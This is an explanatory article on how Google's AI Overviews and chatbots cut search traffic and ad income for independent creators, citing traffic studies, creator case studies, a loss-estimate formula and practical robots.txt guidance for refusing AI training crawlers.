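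The study used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. In the 499,927 English articles that had a German version, average monthly search visits fell from 4,222 before May 2024 to 3,559 afterwards, or by 15.7%. Visits to the German versions fell by 10.8% over the same period without Overviews, so a simple before-and-after comparison of the English articles would overstate the effect of Overviews. If the English articles had followed the German trend, they would have received about 3,764 visits a month. The actual figure was 5.45% lower. A separate comparison of 530,873 English articles with their French versions gave a reduction of 4.82%.

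Those percentages are far below 39.8% because Agarwal and Sen measured the effect on searches that triggered an Overview, while Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan averaged over all search visits to English Wikipedia. Most of those visits involved no Overview, since only about 40% of the site's traffic comes from the United States, Overviews appeared on a minority of American searches, and the visit counts include other search engines.

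A rough calculation shows how much this dilutes the effect. Suppose 40% of readers are American, 18% of their searches show an Overview, as in the Pew data, and each Overview reduces clicks by 39.8%. The overall loss would then be 2.9%. With the 41% of searches that showed an Overview in the 2026 experiment, it would be 6.5%. The Wikipedia estimates fall between these figures, so the two studies are compatible. The calculation leaves out Google's launch of Overviews in Britain, India and four other countries in August 2024, and it assumes that searches leading to Wikipedia are like any others.

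The same arithmetic gives a first estimate for a small site. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on about 65% of searches phrased as questions. If a blog would normally get 65% of its search visits from searches that now show an Overview, and it loses the average share of clicks on them, its search traffic falls by about 26%. A blog that people mostly find by typing its name would lose much less.

The Wikipedia result assumes that English and German readers' habits would have changed in the same way without Overviews. If English speakers took up chatbots faster in 2024, for example, the method would wrongly attribute the lost visits to Overviews. The researchers calculated that the loss remained statistically clear only if differences between the language editions' trends after May 2024 were no more than 40% as large as the biggest earlier difference in the German comparison, and 35% in the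 French one. A comparison with Japanese articles gave a much larger loss, 16.5%, but the researchers use it only to support the direction of the effect because that edition's audience is so different. An earlier estimate of about 15% still circulates, and Zhang and colleagues cite it.

Wikipedia lost traffic even though it is one of the sources that AI summaries cite most. If links in AI Overviews brought many extra visits, Wikipedia should have been among the sites that gained the most.

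### Why Reddit may have gained

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite effect on Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities by subject. Google's ordinary results include Reddit's adult communities, but its Overviews don't cite them, so the researchers used them as a comparison group. After Google extended Overviews to more countries in August 2024, daily comments in 70,683 general communities rose by 12.0%, and the number of commenters by 12.4%, relative to 34,329 adult communities.

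Their explanation is that a summary can replace a fact but not a discussion. They used a language model to sort the communities by whether a reader could get most of the value without reading the comments. Communities built on opinions and personal experience gained 2.3 times as many extra comments as those built on facts. This advantage in comments disappeared after Google launched AI Mode worldwide in August 2025. The researchers think AI Mode's follow-up answers met more of the need that had sent people to Reddit.

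The estimated gain may not mean more visits, because the researchers counted comments, and a site can attract more commenters while losing readers who don't comment. The estimate also depends on the comparison group. Average daily comments rose from 105.4 to 114.5 in the general communities and fell from 32.3 to 28.8 in the adult communities used for comparison. That fall accounts for more than a quarter of the estimated gain and may have had other causes.

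Different kinds of Reddit community can also diverge without AI. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, found that information-seeking and hobby communities were already diverging before ChatGPT existed, at rates similar to the effects that other researchers had attributed to it. Zhang and colleagues found no significant earlier trend in comments, but their result for comments would lose statistical significance if the later drift were more than 30% as large as the biggest earlier shift.

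Even if Reddit did gain, a food blog may not. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note that Overviews cite Reddit heavily, though it often doesn't rank near the top of the ordinary results. Reddit could therefore gain a lot of attention without losing many clicks. A blog that already ranks first for "how long to bake a Christmas cake" has more clicks to lose and less attention to gain. A little-known site that Google cites but ranks on the second page is more like Reddit, and could gain a few visits.

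### When readers ask a chatbot first

Some people now start with a chatbot instead of a search engine. In *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) followed 2,041 American households that began using AI chatbots regularly in late 2022 or 2023, and compared them with households that had not yet started. Their searching hardly changed for about 20 weeks, then fell. According to UCLA Anderson Review, it eventually dropped to 21.7% below its earlier level. Searches with words like "how" and "why" fell sharply, while searches for a site by name did not.

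Small sites accounted for most of the loss. The researchers ranked websites by traffic and split them into four groups with equal total traffic. The top group had seven sites, and the bottom group had about 4.5 million. Traffic from the new chatbot users to the bottom group fell by 41.8%, but traffic to the 500 largest sites did not decline significantly.

This is unusually direct evidence about sites of the size that independent creators run, but the 41.8% drop is only among people who had started using chatbots, not in the sites' total traffic. It also counts browser requests, and one page view can generate many of them. Nearly all the chatbots of 2022 and 2023 answered from training alone and gave no links, so the results may not hold for today's services.

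*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion from similar data for 2019 to 2024. After people started using a chatbot, they visited more distinct websites and, for a short time, searched more. But visiting more sites does not necessarily mean making more visits in total. In both studies, people chose when to start using a chatbot, and someone who starts while looking for a job or planning a trip would browse more anyway.

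The two findings about search may describe different stages of AI use. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found both patterns in the same households, using American desktop data from October 2024 to July 2025. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for the first few weeks after people started using ChatGPT, then fell by about 39% of their earlier average by weeks 20 to 30.

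The households in that comparison also chose when to start, so Shi and colleagues studied a change that users had not chosen. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT's web search available to people without an account. Existing users who gained access showed no detectable overall change in conventional searching compared with people who had used Google's Gemini. But households that had previously searched relatively little made 35.8% fewer searches. Chatbot web search therefore seems to replace Google for some people, while others keep using both.

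### How few visits AI answer engines send back

An AI answer engine could make up for lost search traffic by sending readers to its sources. A common measure of this is the crawl-to-referral ratio, the number of pages a company's crawlers fetch for each visit it sends. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites Cloudflare data from mid-2025 that put Google's ratio at about 14 pages per visit, close to the figure of 15 that Cloudflare's chief executive gave that May.

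The ratio is a poor measure of substitution. Crawling millions of pages for training raises a company's ratio even if no reader has asked a question, and answering thousands of questions from one stored copy keeps it low even if those answers replace many visits. The share of answers that lead to a visit is a better measure. In February 2025 TollBit, a marketplace where publishers sell access to AI companies, found that AI search services produced 95.7% less click-through traffic than Google searches, according to Columbia Journalism Review. TollBit profits when publishers decide to charge AI companies, but independent browsing data also show a large gap.

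Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to at least one visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The monthly rate for ChatGPT rose from about 2.6% to a peak of 6.7% during the study. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because a session can contain several questions and some sessions involve no web search. The gap in average visits was much smaller, at about 0.41 per ChatGPT session and 0.51 per Google search, because a few ChatGPT sessions produced many visits.

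The share of visits going to ad-supported websites was 27.5 percentage points lower for ChatGPT than for Google, while reference works, software tools and academic sites received larger shares. So ChatGPT sends fewer visits than Google, and a smaller share of them goes to bloggers who depend on display ads.

ChatGPT sent publishers 1.2 billion visits between September and November 2025, 52% more than a year earlier, according to Similarweb data reported by AdExchanger. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's. But visits from ChatGPT have not yet replaced much of the traffic that search used to bring. At the publishers Chartbeat tracks, page views from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of the total, Axios reports.

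## From lost visits to lost income

A creator can estimate how many visits AI Overviews cost a site by multiplying three numbers:

share of visits lost = (share of visits from Google) × (share of those from searches with an Overview) × (cut in clicks when an Overview appears)

A site with 100,000 visits a month that earns $25 per thousand visits makes $2,500 a month. Suppose 70% of its visits come from Google, and half of those come from searches that now show an Overview. If Overviews cut those clicks by 39.8%, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the site loses 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.398, or about 14% of its visits. If the remaining visits earn as much as before, the site loses about $350 a month.

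The first two numbers should describe the site's traffic before Overviews, because a site that has already lost Google visits now gets a smaller share of its traffic from Google. Dangerous Business' *How Google and AI are Killing Travel Blogs Like Mine*, one travel blogger's account of 2024, puts Google's share at roughly 75%. The second number, the share of searches that show an Overview, has been growing. SE Ranking's *AI Overviews just launched in France* reports Overviews on about 53% of searches in France and Germany and 56% in Spain. At the magazine publisher People Inc., the share of search terms with an Overview rose from 35% to 55% between the first and second quarters of 2025, according to AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*. For a site that gets 70% of its visits from Google, the same rise would increase the estimated loss from 10% to 15%.

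The table applies the formula to four sites that each earned $2,500 a month.

| Site | From Google | Searches with an Overview | Visits lost | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many regular readers | 30% | 50% | 6% | $149 |
| The example above | 70% | 50% | 14% | $348 |
| Mostly "how to" pages | 70% | 84% | 23% | $585 |
| An Overview on every search | 70% | 100% | 28% | $697 |

Before Google launched Overviews in May 2024, the ad network Raptive told its creators that its tests pointed to a 25% drop in search traffic. By the formula, that would require Overviews on about 63% of searches. Search Engine Land's *Google SGE could cost publishers $2 billion in ad revenue* gives an earlier and much wider forecast from Raptive, a loss of 20% to 60% of search traffic. After the launch, Raptive's Marc McCollum told Digiday that 25% might be at the very low end. A year later the effect on Raptive's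 clients was still smaller than 25%, though the company expected it to grow as Google showed more Overviews. The often-quoted $2 billion a year in lost ad revenue comes from these forecasts, so it isn't a measured loss.

### Why a fall of 80% needs other causes

A site that gets 70% of its visits from Google and sees an average cut in clicks can lose at most 28% of its visits to Overviews. Many creators have reported losses of 70% to 90%. If the site lost the full 28% to Overviews, other causes would have to remove 72% of its remaining visits for the total loss to reach 80%.

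Changes to Google's ranking are the best-documented of these causes. Google released a "helpful content" update in September 2023 and another large update in March 2024, and many small sites dropped in the results or disappeared from them. The Star's *Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling ‘betrayed’* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg investigation, reports that Morgan McBride, who runs the home-improvement site Charleston Crafted, posed in March 2024 for a Google advertisement about how search had helped the family business. When the advertisement ran about a month later, the site's traffic from Google had fallen by more than 70%. Google was already testing AI answers but didn't make them standard until May.

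Other creators' losses also began too early for Overviews to be the main cause. In October 2024, Google invited about 20 of them to its headquarters. Mike Hardaker, who reviews outdoor gear at Mountain Weekly News, said at the meeting that most of the group had received little or no traffic for more than a year. The site had grossed $250,000 in 2023, but by the meeting Hardaker was relying on a food bank. According to Dangerous Business, a Google update in summer 2025 restored some search traffic to blogs that earlier updates had hurt. Overviews were spreading at the time, so the recovery also suggests that ranking changes contributed to the losses.

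The formula can also understate the effect of Overviews on a particular site, because 39.8% is an average. An Overview that answers the whole question may reduce clicks far more than one that only introduces a subject.

The formula also leaves out people who no longer search on Google at all. Padilla and colleagues found that visits to the smallest sites fell by 41.8% among households that started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023.

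Something besides Google also seems to have reduced visits to Dangerous Business, judging by its own figures. Its visits from Google fell by about a third, from more than 1.3 million in 2023 to around 870,000 in 2024. But Google supplied roughly 75% of its traffic in both years, so visits from other sources must have fallen by about a third as well.

### Losses by size and kind of site

Small publishers (1,000 to 10,000 page views a day) lost 60% of their search referrals over two years, according to Chartbeat data reported by Axios. Those with 10,000 to 100,000 daily page views lost 47%, and larger ones lost 22%. A blog that earns $4,000 a month from ads at the average rate in Productive Blogging's survey would be in the smallest group.

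Even if Overviews appeared on every search, the average cut in clicks would not account for a 60% loss of search referrals. The gap between large and small sites may also be partly due to how Chartbeat sorted them. If it used their present size, some sites count as small because they lost so much traffic.

Total page views at Chartbeat's publishers fell only 6% between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considers normal for a year with fewer elections. News publishers made up for some of the lost search visits with direct visits and clicks between pages on their own sites. A blog whose readers come once, for one answer, gets fewer direct visits and fewer clicks between pages.

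Graphite's *Debunking The Myth That Search Is Dying* argues that the losses are much smaller than people think. Using Similarweb's estimates for more than 40,000 of the largest American sites, it found that visits from search fell 2.5% between 2024 and 2025. Cooking, health, news and entertainment sites each lost more than 10%, while clothing and shopping sites gained. Ethan Smith, who wrote it, runs a company that sells search engine optimisation and acknowledges a financial interest in showing that search is healthy. The data are still useful, but every site in the sample had at least 100,000 visits a month, which excludes most one-person sites.

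For Bloomberg, Similarweb also examined 67 small and medium-sized sites about fashion, travel, home improvement and cooking. Traffic fell in all four categories, with the largest drop in travel. Google objected that the sample doesn't represent overall search traffic. It doesn't, but these sites are much more like an independent creator's site than the 40,000 largest sites are.

Large British publishers lost search traffic more slowly. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, describes a study of eight publishing groups for the AOP, their trade association. Their visits from Google search fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. News publishers lost about 5%, while consumer and business publishers lost 18%. The forecast in the title assumes the same fall every quarter until the third quarter of 2027. A single change from winter to spring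 is weak evidence for that, because traffic can change with the seasons alone. For example, visits to travel pages rose 22%, perhaps because people were planning summer holidays.

Search Engine Journal's *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven’t Hurt Its Audience So Far* reports on the French newspaper about seven weeks after Google launched Overviews in France in summer 2026. Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, said its audience had shown only the usual seasonal changes. But he gave no separate figure for visits from Google, and Le Monde's apps supplied 36% of the group's traffic that August. Dreyfus also said that search brings about half the visits to large news sites, so losing 30% of search traffic would reduce their total visits by 15%. Seven weeks that include the August holidays are too short a period to judge by, but Le Monde's English edition has had longer exposure, because most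 of its readers live in countries that already had Overviews. Its traffic grew 7% in the first half of 2026.

### Clean Eating Kitchen, The Planet D and Stereogum

Carrie Forrest has run the food blog Clean Eating Kitchen since 2009. Bauman (2026) reports in *How Carrie Forrest Is Rebuilding After Losing 80% of Her Traffic* that around 2022 the blog had nearly a million page views a month and earned $20,000 to $30,000 a month from ads. By spring 2026 it had about 200,000 page views a month and earned $4,000 to $5,000. Ad revenue per thousand page views was $20 to $30 at the peak and $20 to $25 after the fall, so nearly all the lost ad income came from the drop in page views. Income from Amazon links fell by about 94%, from about $35,000 a year to between $150 and $200 a month.

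Forrest mainly blames AI Overviews, and the timing partly fits. In Food Blogger Pro's *Reinventing a Food Blog After an 80% Traffic Drop*, Forrest recalls some "wobbling" in early 2024 and a clear fall that summer. But the blog's peak traffic had depended partly on web stories, a slideshow format that Google once promoted in its results. Forrest's roughly 400 stories brought hundreds of thousands of page views a month until Google largely stopped showing them. The blog had also lost 60% of its traffic to a ranking update years earlier, and recovered. Forrest published or republished about 350 posts in 2023 but now produces closer to 50 a year. That cut was probably more a result of the lost income than a cause of it, though fewer new posts also bring fewer new visits.

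The Planet D was a travel blog that Dave Bouskill and Debra Corbeil started in Toronto in 2008. Google eventually supplied 90% of its traffic. The Star reports that in the first few months after AI Overviews launched, the blog's traffic fell by half and the couple laid off staff. When traffic was down 90%, and revenue almost as much, they stopped updating the blog and turned to YouTube.

Overviews alone can't plausibly explain even the first of those losses. To halve the traffic of a site that gets 90% of its visits from Google, they would have had to appear on at least 56% of the searches that brought it readers and take every click from those searches. In March 2025, months later, they appeared on about 18% of the searches in the Pew data. The Planet D may have depended on searches that were unusually likely to show Overviews, but the ranking changes of the same period more likely caused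 much of the loss.

Stereogum, a music site with a very small staff, has published a figure for lost income but not for traffic. Its founder, Scott Lapatine, wrote in late 2025 that Google's move to AI search had cut ad revenue by 70% that year. His post, *Getting Killed By AI*, also says that Facebook and X had already hurt the site by showing fewer links, and that millions of readers a month still come directly. Overviews don't affect those direct visits, so a 70% loss from Overviews is harder to explain. The post also says that traffic had set a record every year since 2020. Either that run ended before 2025, or part of the lost revenue came from something other than lost readers, such as lower ad prices.

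### Which pages lose most

Forrest's most exposed posts had titles like "how to freeze sweet potatoes" and "how to cut a banana". They often reached the top of Google the day after publication, and Forrest says an Overview now answers every one of them. Such pages do badly on two of the formula's terms, because Google shows an Overview on about 84% of searches that begin with "how", and people who get a simple answer there have little reason to click.

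The AOP's data show the same pattern at large publishers. Visits from Google to guides and how-to articles fell by more than 20% in one quarter, and visits to food and drink how-tos fell by 54%. Visits to opinion pieces rose by 4% and to interviews by 1%. Readers can learn from an Overview that a critic disliked a restaurant, but they still have to open the review to enjoy the critic's writing.

A page's subject predicts losses less well than its format. Visits to health pages rose 7% in the AOP study but fell by more than 10% in Graphite's. Search Engine Journal quotes Dreyfus as saying, based on conversations with other publishers, that some health, food and car publishers elsewhere in Europe may have lost up to half their audience. These sources cover different countries, periods and sizes of site, and a "health" page can be a list of symptoms or a long interview with a patient.

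Product reviews fell by only 1% in the AOP study, but that was in spring 2025. Since then, Overviews have spread to more searches by people who want to buy something. Commercial searches made up 6% of those with an Overview in January 2025 and 19% in October, according to Semrush figures in AdExchanger. Gisele Navarro of HouseFresh, which reviews air purifiers, told Bloomberg that more people seemed to be seeing the site's work in Overviews while fewer clicked through. These are the most valuable searches for a site that relies on shop commissions.

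Food blogs face a further risk from a Google feature that summarises their recipes in search results. Google tested it with bloggers it paid to take part. Raptive estimates that a full launch would halve traffic to food blogs, but Google had not released the feature at the time.

### When income falls faster than visits

There is much less direct evidence about income than about traffic. The experiment and the Wikipedia study counted clicks and visits, and Chartbeat counted referrals. Most figures for lost earnings come from site owners who chose to talk about a bad year, and owners whose sites are doing well have less reason to publish their earnings.

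Data on ad auctions come closer to measuring income than visit counts do. Pubstack, which sells advertising technology to publishers, tracked the number of auctions on a group of French sites. Auctions on specialist sites were down 10.9% from a year earlier in July 2026 and 17.7% in August. On news sites, the year-on-year decline grew from 10.8% to 15.6%, while entertainment sites improved. Fewer auctions usually mean fewer ads sold, but the counts don't include prices. Pubstack warns that the data can't show whether Overviews hurt one kind of site more than another.

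Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimated what Wikipedia's lost visits would have been worth if it carried ads, which it does not. They put the loss at about 100 million search visits a month, a fall of only about 5%. They then assumed that each page had 5.22 ad spaces, that advertisers filled 75% to 90% of them, paying $3.28 to $9.37 per thousand ads, and that the site kept 70% of the revenue. That gives $8.99 to $30.81 per thousand page views, or $10.8 million to $37.1 million a year. They counted one page per lost visit, so the estimate leaves out any further pages those readers would have opened.

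When the rate per thousand visits stays the same, ad revenue falls in proportion to traffic. Dangerous Business lost about a third of its Google visits in 2024 and 34% of its ad income. But creators' income is what remains after costs, and hosting, software and security cost about the same however many people visit. Suppose the site in the opening example spends $1,000 of its $2,500 monthly revenue on these. Losing 14% of its visits would reduce the owner's profit from $1,500 to about $1,150, or by 23%. Losing 60% would leave no profit.

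Forrest's business once supported about 13 subcontractors, including writers and food photographers, but Forrest has let nearly all of them go. In an early 2026 interview with Food Blogger Pro, Forrest expected only to break even that year, despite ad revenue that many bloggers would envy.

A small fall in traffic can greatly reduce a creator's income if it leaves their site below the minimum for a better-paying ad network. Suppose a creator with 30,000 page views a month could join Raptive, whose minimum is 25,000, and earn $25 per thousand views, or $750 a month. If traffic falls 20% before the creator applies, the site has 24,000 page views and no longer qualifies. On a network that pays $12 per thousand, it would earn $288 a month, which is 62% less. These minimums apply to new applicants, and a network may keep a member whose traffic later falls below them.

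Earnings per page view can fall too. In Productive Blogging's survey, bloggers whose main income was affiliate links earned 14% less per thousand page views than a year earlier. Forrest's Amazon income also fell by more than page views did. One possible reason is that the readers who still arrive are less ready to buy, but an average from one survey and one blogger's accounts aren't enough to confirm that.

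### Whether creators write less

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told NPR, "If content creators can't get compensated for their content ..." (Michigan Public, *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search*). That would hurt AI companies as well as readers, since AI answers depend on new pages.

Besides The Planet D, at least three of the roughly 20 sites whose owners Google invited to its headquarters have shut down, though Google says that group doesn't represent creators in general. In *AI, Search, and the Travel Creator*, Nomadic Matt predicts a slower decline, offered as a personal theory, in which established bloggers update less and less as revenue fades and they turn to video or other work.

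Researchers have studied AI's effect on new writing mostly at sites whose contributors work for free. Studies by Burtch and colleagues and by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, both cited by Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, found less participation and fewer new questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's launch. Programmers there answer one another's questions without pay, so lost income can't explain the decline. It is more likely that people ask the chatbot instead of posting their questions, which means fewer questions get public answers.

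ChatGPT seems to have affected Wikipedia's readers more than its editors. According to the same review, Lyu and colleagues compared popular, recently created articles after ChatGPT's launch and found that those most similar to its output lost more readers than the others. The evidence that people also edited them less was weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that comments on Reddit may even have increased after Google introduced AI Overviews. These studies may understate the effect on independent sites, because volunteers can keep writing for a smaller audience as long as they enjoy it, while creators who pay their rent from a website have less choice. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe the risk that lower traffic weakens the incentive to write, but they didn't measure it.

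Counting the missing posts would also overstate what readers lose. One of Forrest's old successes was a post about yellow fruits, written because keyword data showed that people searched for the phrase. Such posts did little for the blog's core readers, and Forrest has mostly stopped publishing them. Forrest now writes the remaining 50 or so posts a year without hired writers.

All About Berlin would be harder to replace. Nicolas Bouliane has run this site of guides to living in the city since 2017 and has earned a living from it since 2020. Government offices refer people to the guides, and Berlin's immigration office uses the site's data about that office. The site has lost 75% of its traffic, and Bouliane attributes the loss to Overviews in *AI is killing All About Berlin*. Other website owners have told Bouliane that they keep their sites online but no longer update them. Bouliane now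 spends the working day preparing for another way to pay the rent rather than writing new guides.

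## Telling AI crawlers to stay away

Creators can ask AI companies not to copy their sites, usually with a robots.txt file, which is free and takes a few minutes to write. The file affects only crawlers whose operators choose to follow it, and it does more to limit training than to limit the AI answers that replace visits.

### A text file from 1994

Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed his website with requests, according to *The Case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. Search engines adopted the idea as an informal convention. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it as a proposed standard, RFC 9309. Under that standard, titled *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". A crawler whose operator ignores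 the file can still download every page.

This short file keeps a site open to search crawlers and asks the main training crawlers to stay away:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Meta-ExternalAgent
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: Applebot-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Allow: /
```

The first four lines name crawlers that collect training data for OpenAI, Anthropic, Common Crawl and Meta. Google and Apple treat Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended, which aren't crawlers, as instructions about how to use pages that their ordinary search crawlers fetch. `Disallow: /` covers the whole site, because every address on it has a slash after the domain name, while `Disallow: /recipes/` would cover only the recipes.

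Four large companies have promised to support `__usage_ai-training`, a new shared signal for AI training in general. The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file doesn't name, so the last two lines allow Googlebot, Microsoft's Bingbot and the crawlers that build AI search indexes.

If a group of lines names a crawler, the crawler follows that group and ignores the one under the asterisk. If a blogger blocks a folder of drafts under the asterisk but also writes a separate group for OpenAI's search crawler, that crawler may still fetch the drafts. The robots.txt file must sit at the top level of the site, and a subdomain such as shop.example.com needs its own. According to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*, a common mistake is to put `Disallow: /` under the asterisk and forget that this also blocks Google.

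### Which crawler does what

The larger AI companies use separately named bots to collect training data, build a search index and fetch a page when a user asks about it. The names below come mainly from the companies' documentation, which *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) compiles.

| Company | Training | Search index | Fetch on a user's request | Does it say its training and search crawlers obey? |
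|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | Yes |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | Yes |
| Google | Google-Extended (a control, not a crawler) | Googlebot | | Yes |
| Apple | Applebot-Extended (a control, not a crawler) | Applebot | | Yes |
| Perplexity | | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | Yes |
| Common Crawl | CCBot | | | Yes |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | | Meta-ExternalFetcher | No statement found in a 2025 study |
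| ByteDance | Bytespider | | | No documentation |

Refusing GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, doesn't remove a site from ChatGPT's search results. OpenAI says in its crawler documentation that the settings for its crawlers are independent, and that a site which refuses OAI-SearchBot won't appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though it may still appear as a navigational link. If a site admits both crawlers, OpenAI may use one crawl for both search and training, so a creator who sees only OAI-SearchBot in the server logs can't conclude that the pages stay out of training.

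Page fetches requested by a user are harder to block. OpenAI says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, the agent that makes these fetches, because a user starts them. Until December 2025, OpenAI's documentation listed ChatGPT-User among the crawlers that robots.txt controlled, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. If someone pastes the address of a Christmas cake recipe into ChatGPT and asks for the baking time, the blogger's robots.txt file may not stop ChatGPT from fetching the page.

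Which crawlers a creator refuses matters more for income than how many. Refusing training crawlers doesn't remove the creator's links from ChatGPT, but it doesn't recover the visits that grounded answers replace either. Refusing search crawlers keeps pages out of some of those answers, but loses the few visits they send.

### Why Google-Extended never covered AI Overviews

Many creators have added Google-Extended to their robots.txt files to try to keep their pages out of Google's AI answers, but it doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026). It controls whether Google may use pages to train future Gemini models and to ground answers in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, a service for businesses.

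Google builds AI Overviews and AI Mode from the copy of a site that Googlebot collects for Search, and refusing Google-Extended leaves that copy in place. Refusing Googlebot would remove it, but the site would also lose its ordinary search listings. Google now offers a separate control for the two AI features in Search Console, its service for site owners.

Google-Extended also has a drawback, because it controls both training and grounding with one switch. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) points out that Google documents no way for a site to refuse Gemini training while remaining a source for answers in the Gemini app. Google says the setting doesn't affect a site's inclusion or ranking in Search.

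### From naming crawlers to naming uses

A list of crawler names goes out of date whenever a company launches a new crawler. Several groups have therefore proposed signals that specify how a page may be used, regardless of who fetches it.

The IETF set up a working group for this in January 2025. Its *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) proposes a line for robots.txt, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, which a server could also send with each page. As of August 2026, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defined two categories, training a model that generates content and search, which must link to the original page and excludes AI-written summaries. An owner could allow search and refuse training, but would have no label for grounding, the use that reduces visits to creators' sites. The group had aimed to finish that month, but the vocabulary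 draft still carried a warning that its contents did not reflect consensus.

Cloudflare's content signals do include a setting for grounding, called "AI input", separate from those for search and training. Cloudflare adds a `Content-Signal` line with these settings to the robots.txt files it manages for customers. But Sasson reports that Google's software discards robots.txt lines it doesn't recognise, so a new kind of line has no effect there until Google supports it.

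The shared training signal in the sample file avoids that problem by putting a new name on an ordinary `User-agent` line. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted it to the IETF on 30 October 2026, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI promised support the same day. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will start supporting it on 1 February 2027 and Google aims for early 2027. OpenAI said "the coming months", and Kelley said Anthropic had started work on it. Creators still need the older names until the companies support the new one.

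Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, objects that the announcements did not explain how the signal relates to the IETF's ongoing work or to disputes over competition policy. Kelley's proposal is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted as a standard. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, adds that publishers would still depend on the companies to honour the signal.

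An owner editing a file now has to write out the new name, because a rule under the asterisk doesn't count as a shared training preference. The signal limits what a company does with pages but doesn't stop its crawler from fetching them. At Google it will have the same effect as refusing Google-Extended, including the loss of the site's place in Gemini app answers. OpenAI hasn't explained which it will follow if the shared signal conflicts with a GPTBot rule.

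Some sites put tags called NoArchive or NoCache in their pages to limit Microsoft's use of them for AI, but from 1 March 2027 Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI controls. Pages without a new preference will then count as open to grounding until Microsoft crawls them again. Switching gradually is risky because once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard the old tags on all the other pages.

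### Few creators can use the file, and fewer do

In September 2026, 13% of 668,523 websites had robots.txt rules for AI crawlers, according to specification.website. Some of these rules admit crawlers rather than block them. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 technology start-ups in October 2026 and found that 102 named an AI crawler, but only 18 blocked a training crawler and three an AI search crawler. Start-ups want attention more than most writers do, so among publishers that name AI crawlers, a larger share probably block them.

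Large sites that depend on their content for income began restricting AI crawlers early. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt restrictions on these crawlers grew from almost none to cover more than 5% of the text in widely used training collections and over a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

People who work alone have found it harder to keep AI crawlers away. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, 87% of whom earned money from it. More than 97% wanted some way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 who knew about it and had a personal website, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over the file.

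The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites. Over 78% were on one of eight hosting services, and only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt directly. None of the artists on that version had done so. The researchers bought an account to try it and found the editing screen confusing. Squarespace offered a single button that added rules against ten AI crawlers, but only 49 of the 293 artists there had pressed it.

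These were visual artists, mostly recruited through their own professional networks, whereas a food blogger with a self-hosted site usually has more control over its files. Still, five in six artists left the Squarespace button off, even though it removed nearly all the technical difficulty. Some may not have known it was there. Squarespace also told users that with the button on, "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", which a robots.txt rule can't guarantee.

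### Which crawlers obey

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI crawlers comply with robots.txt. They built two small websites, one whose robots.txt file disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk and one whose file disallowed AI crawlers by name, and recorded all visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven complied, including GPTBot, OAI-SearchBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta-ExternalAgent. Bytespider fetched the file and then fetched pages anyway, so adding its name to the sample file would probably do little to stop it.

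The ninth, ChatGPT-User, visited once without reading the file. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT to open their pages in November 2024, it read the file and stayed out. OpenAI removed the promise from its documentation a year later, so the result is a poor guide to what ChatGPT-User does now.

Small developers' tools complied with robots.txt much less often. The researchers tested 23 crawlers run by outside companies for apps in ChatGPT's store, and only one read the file and obeyed it. Twenty never requested it. Some of their operators may not have considered robots.txt because they were writing a tool to open one page for one person.

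A later controlled study by Kim and colleagues is less reassuring than the results for the seven crawlers that obeyed. According to Mehri and colleagues, it found that compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. This is a problem for creators who want to refuse training, since `Disallow: /` is the strictest rule.

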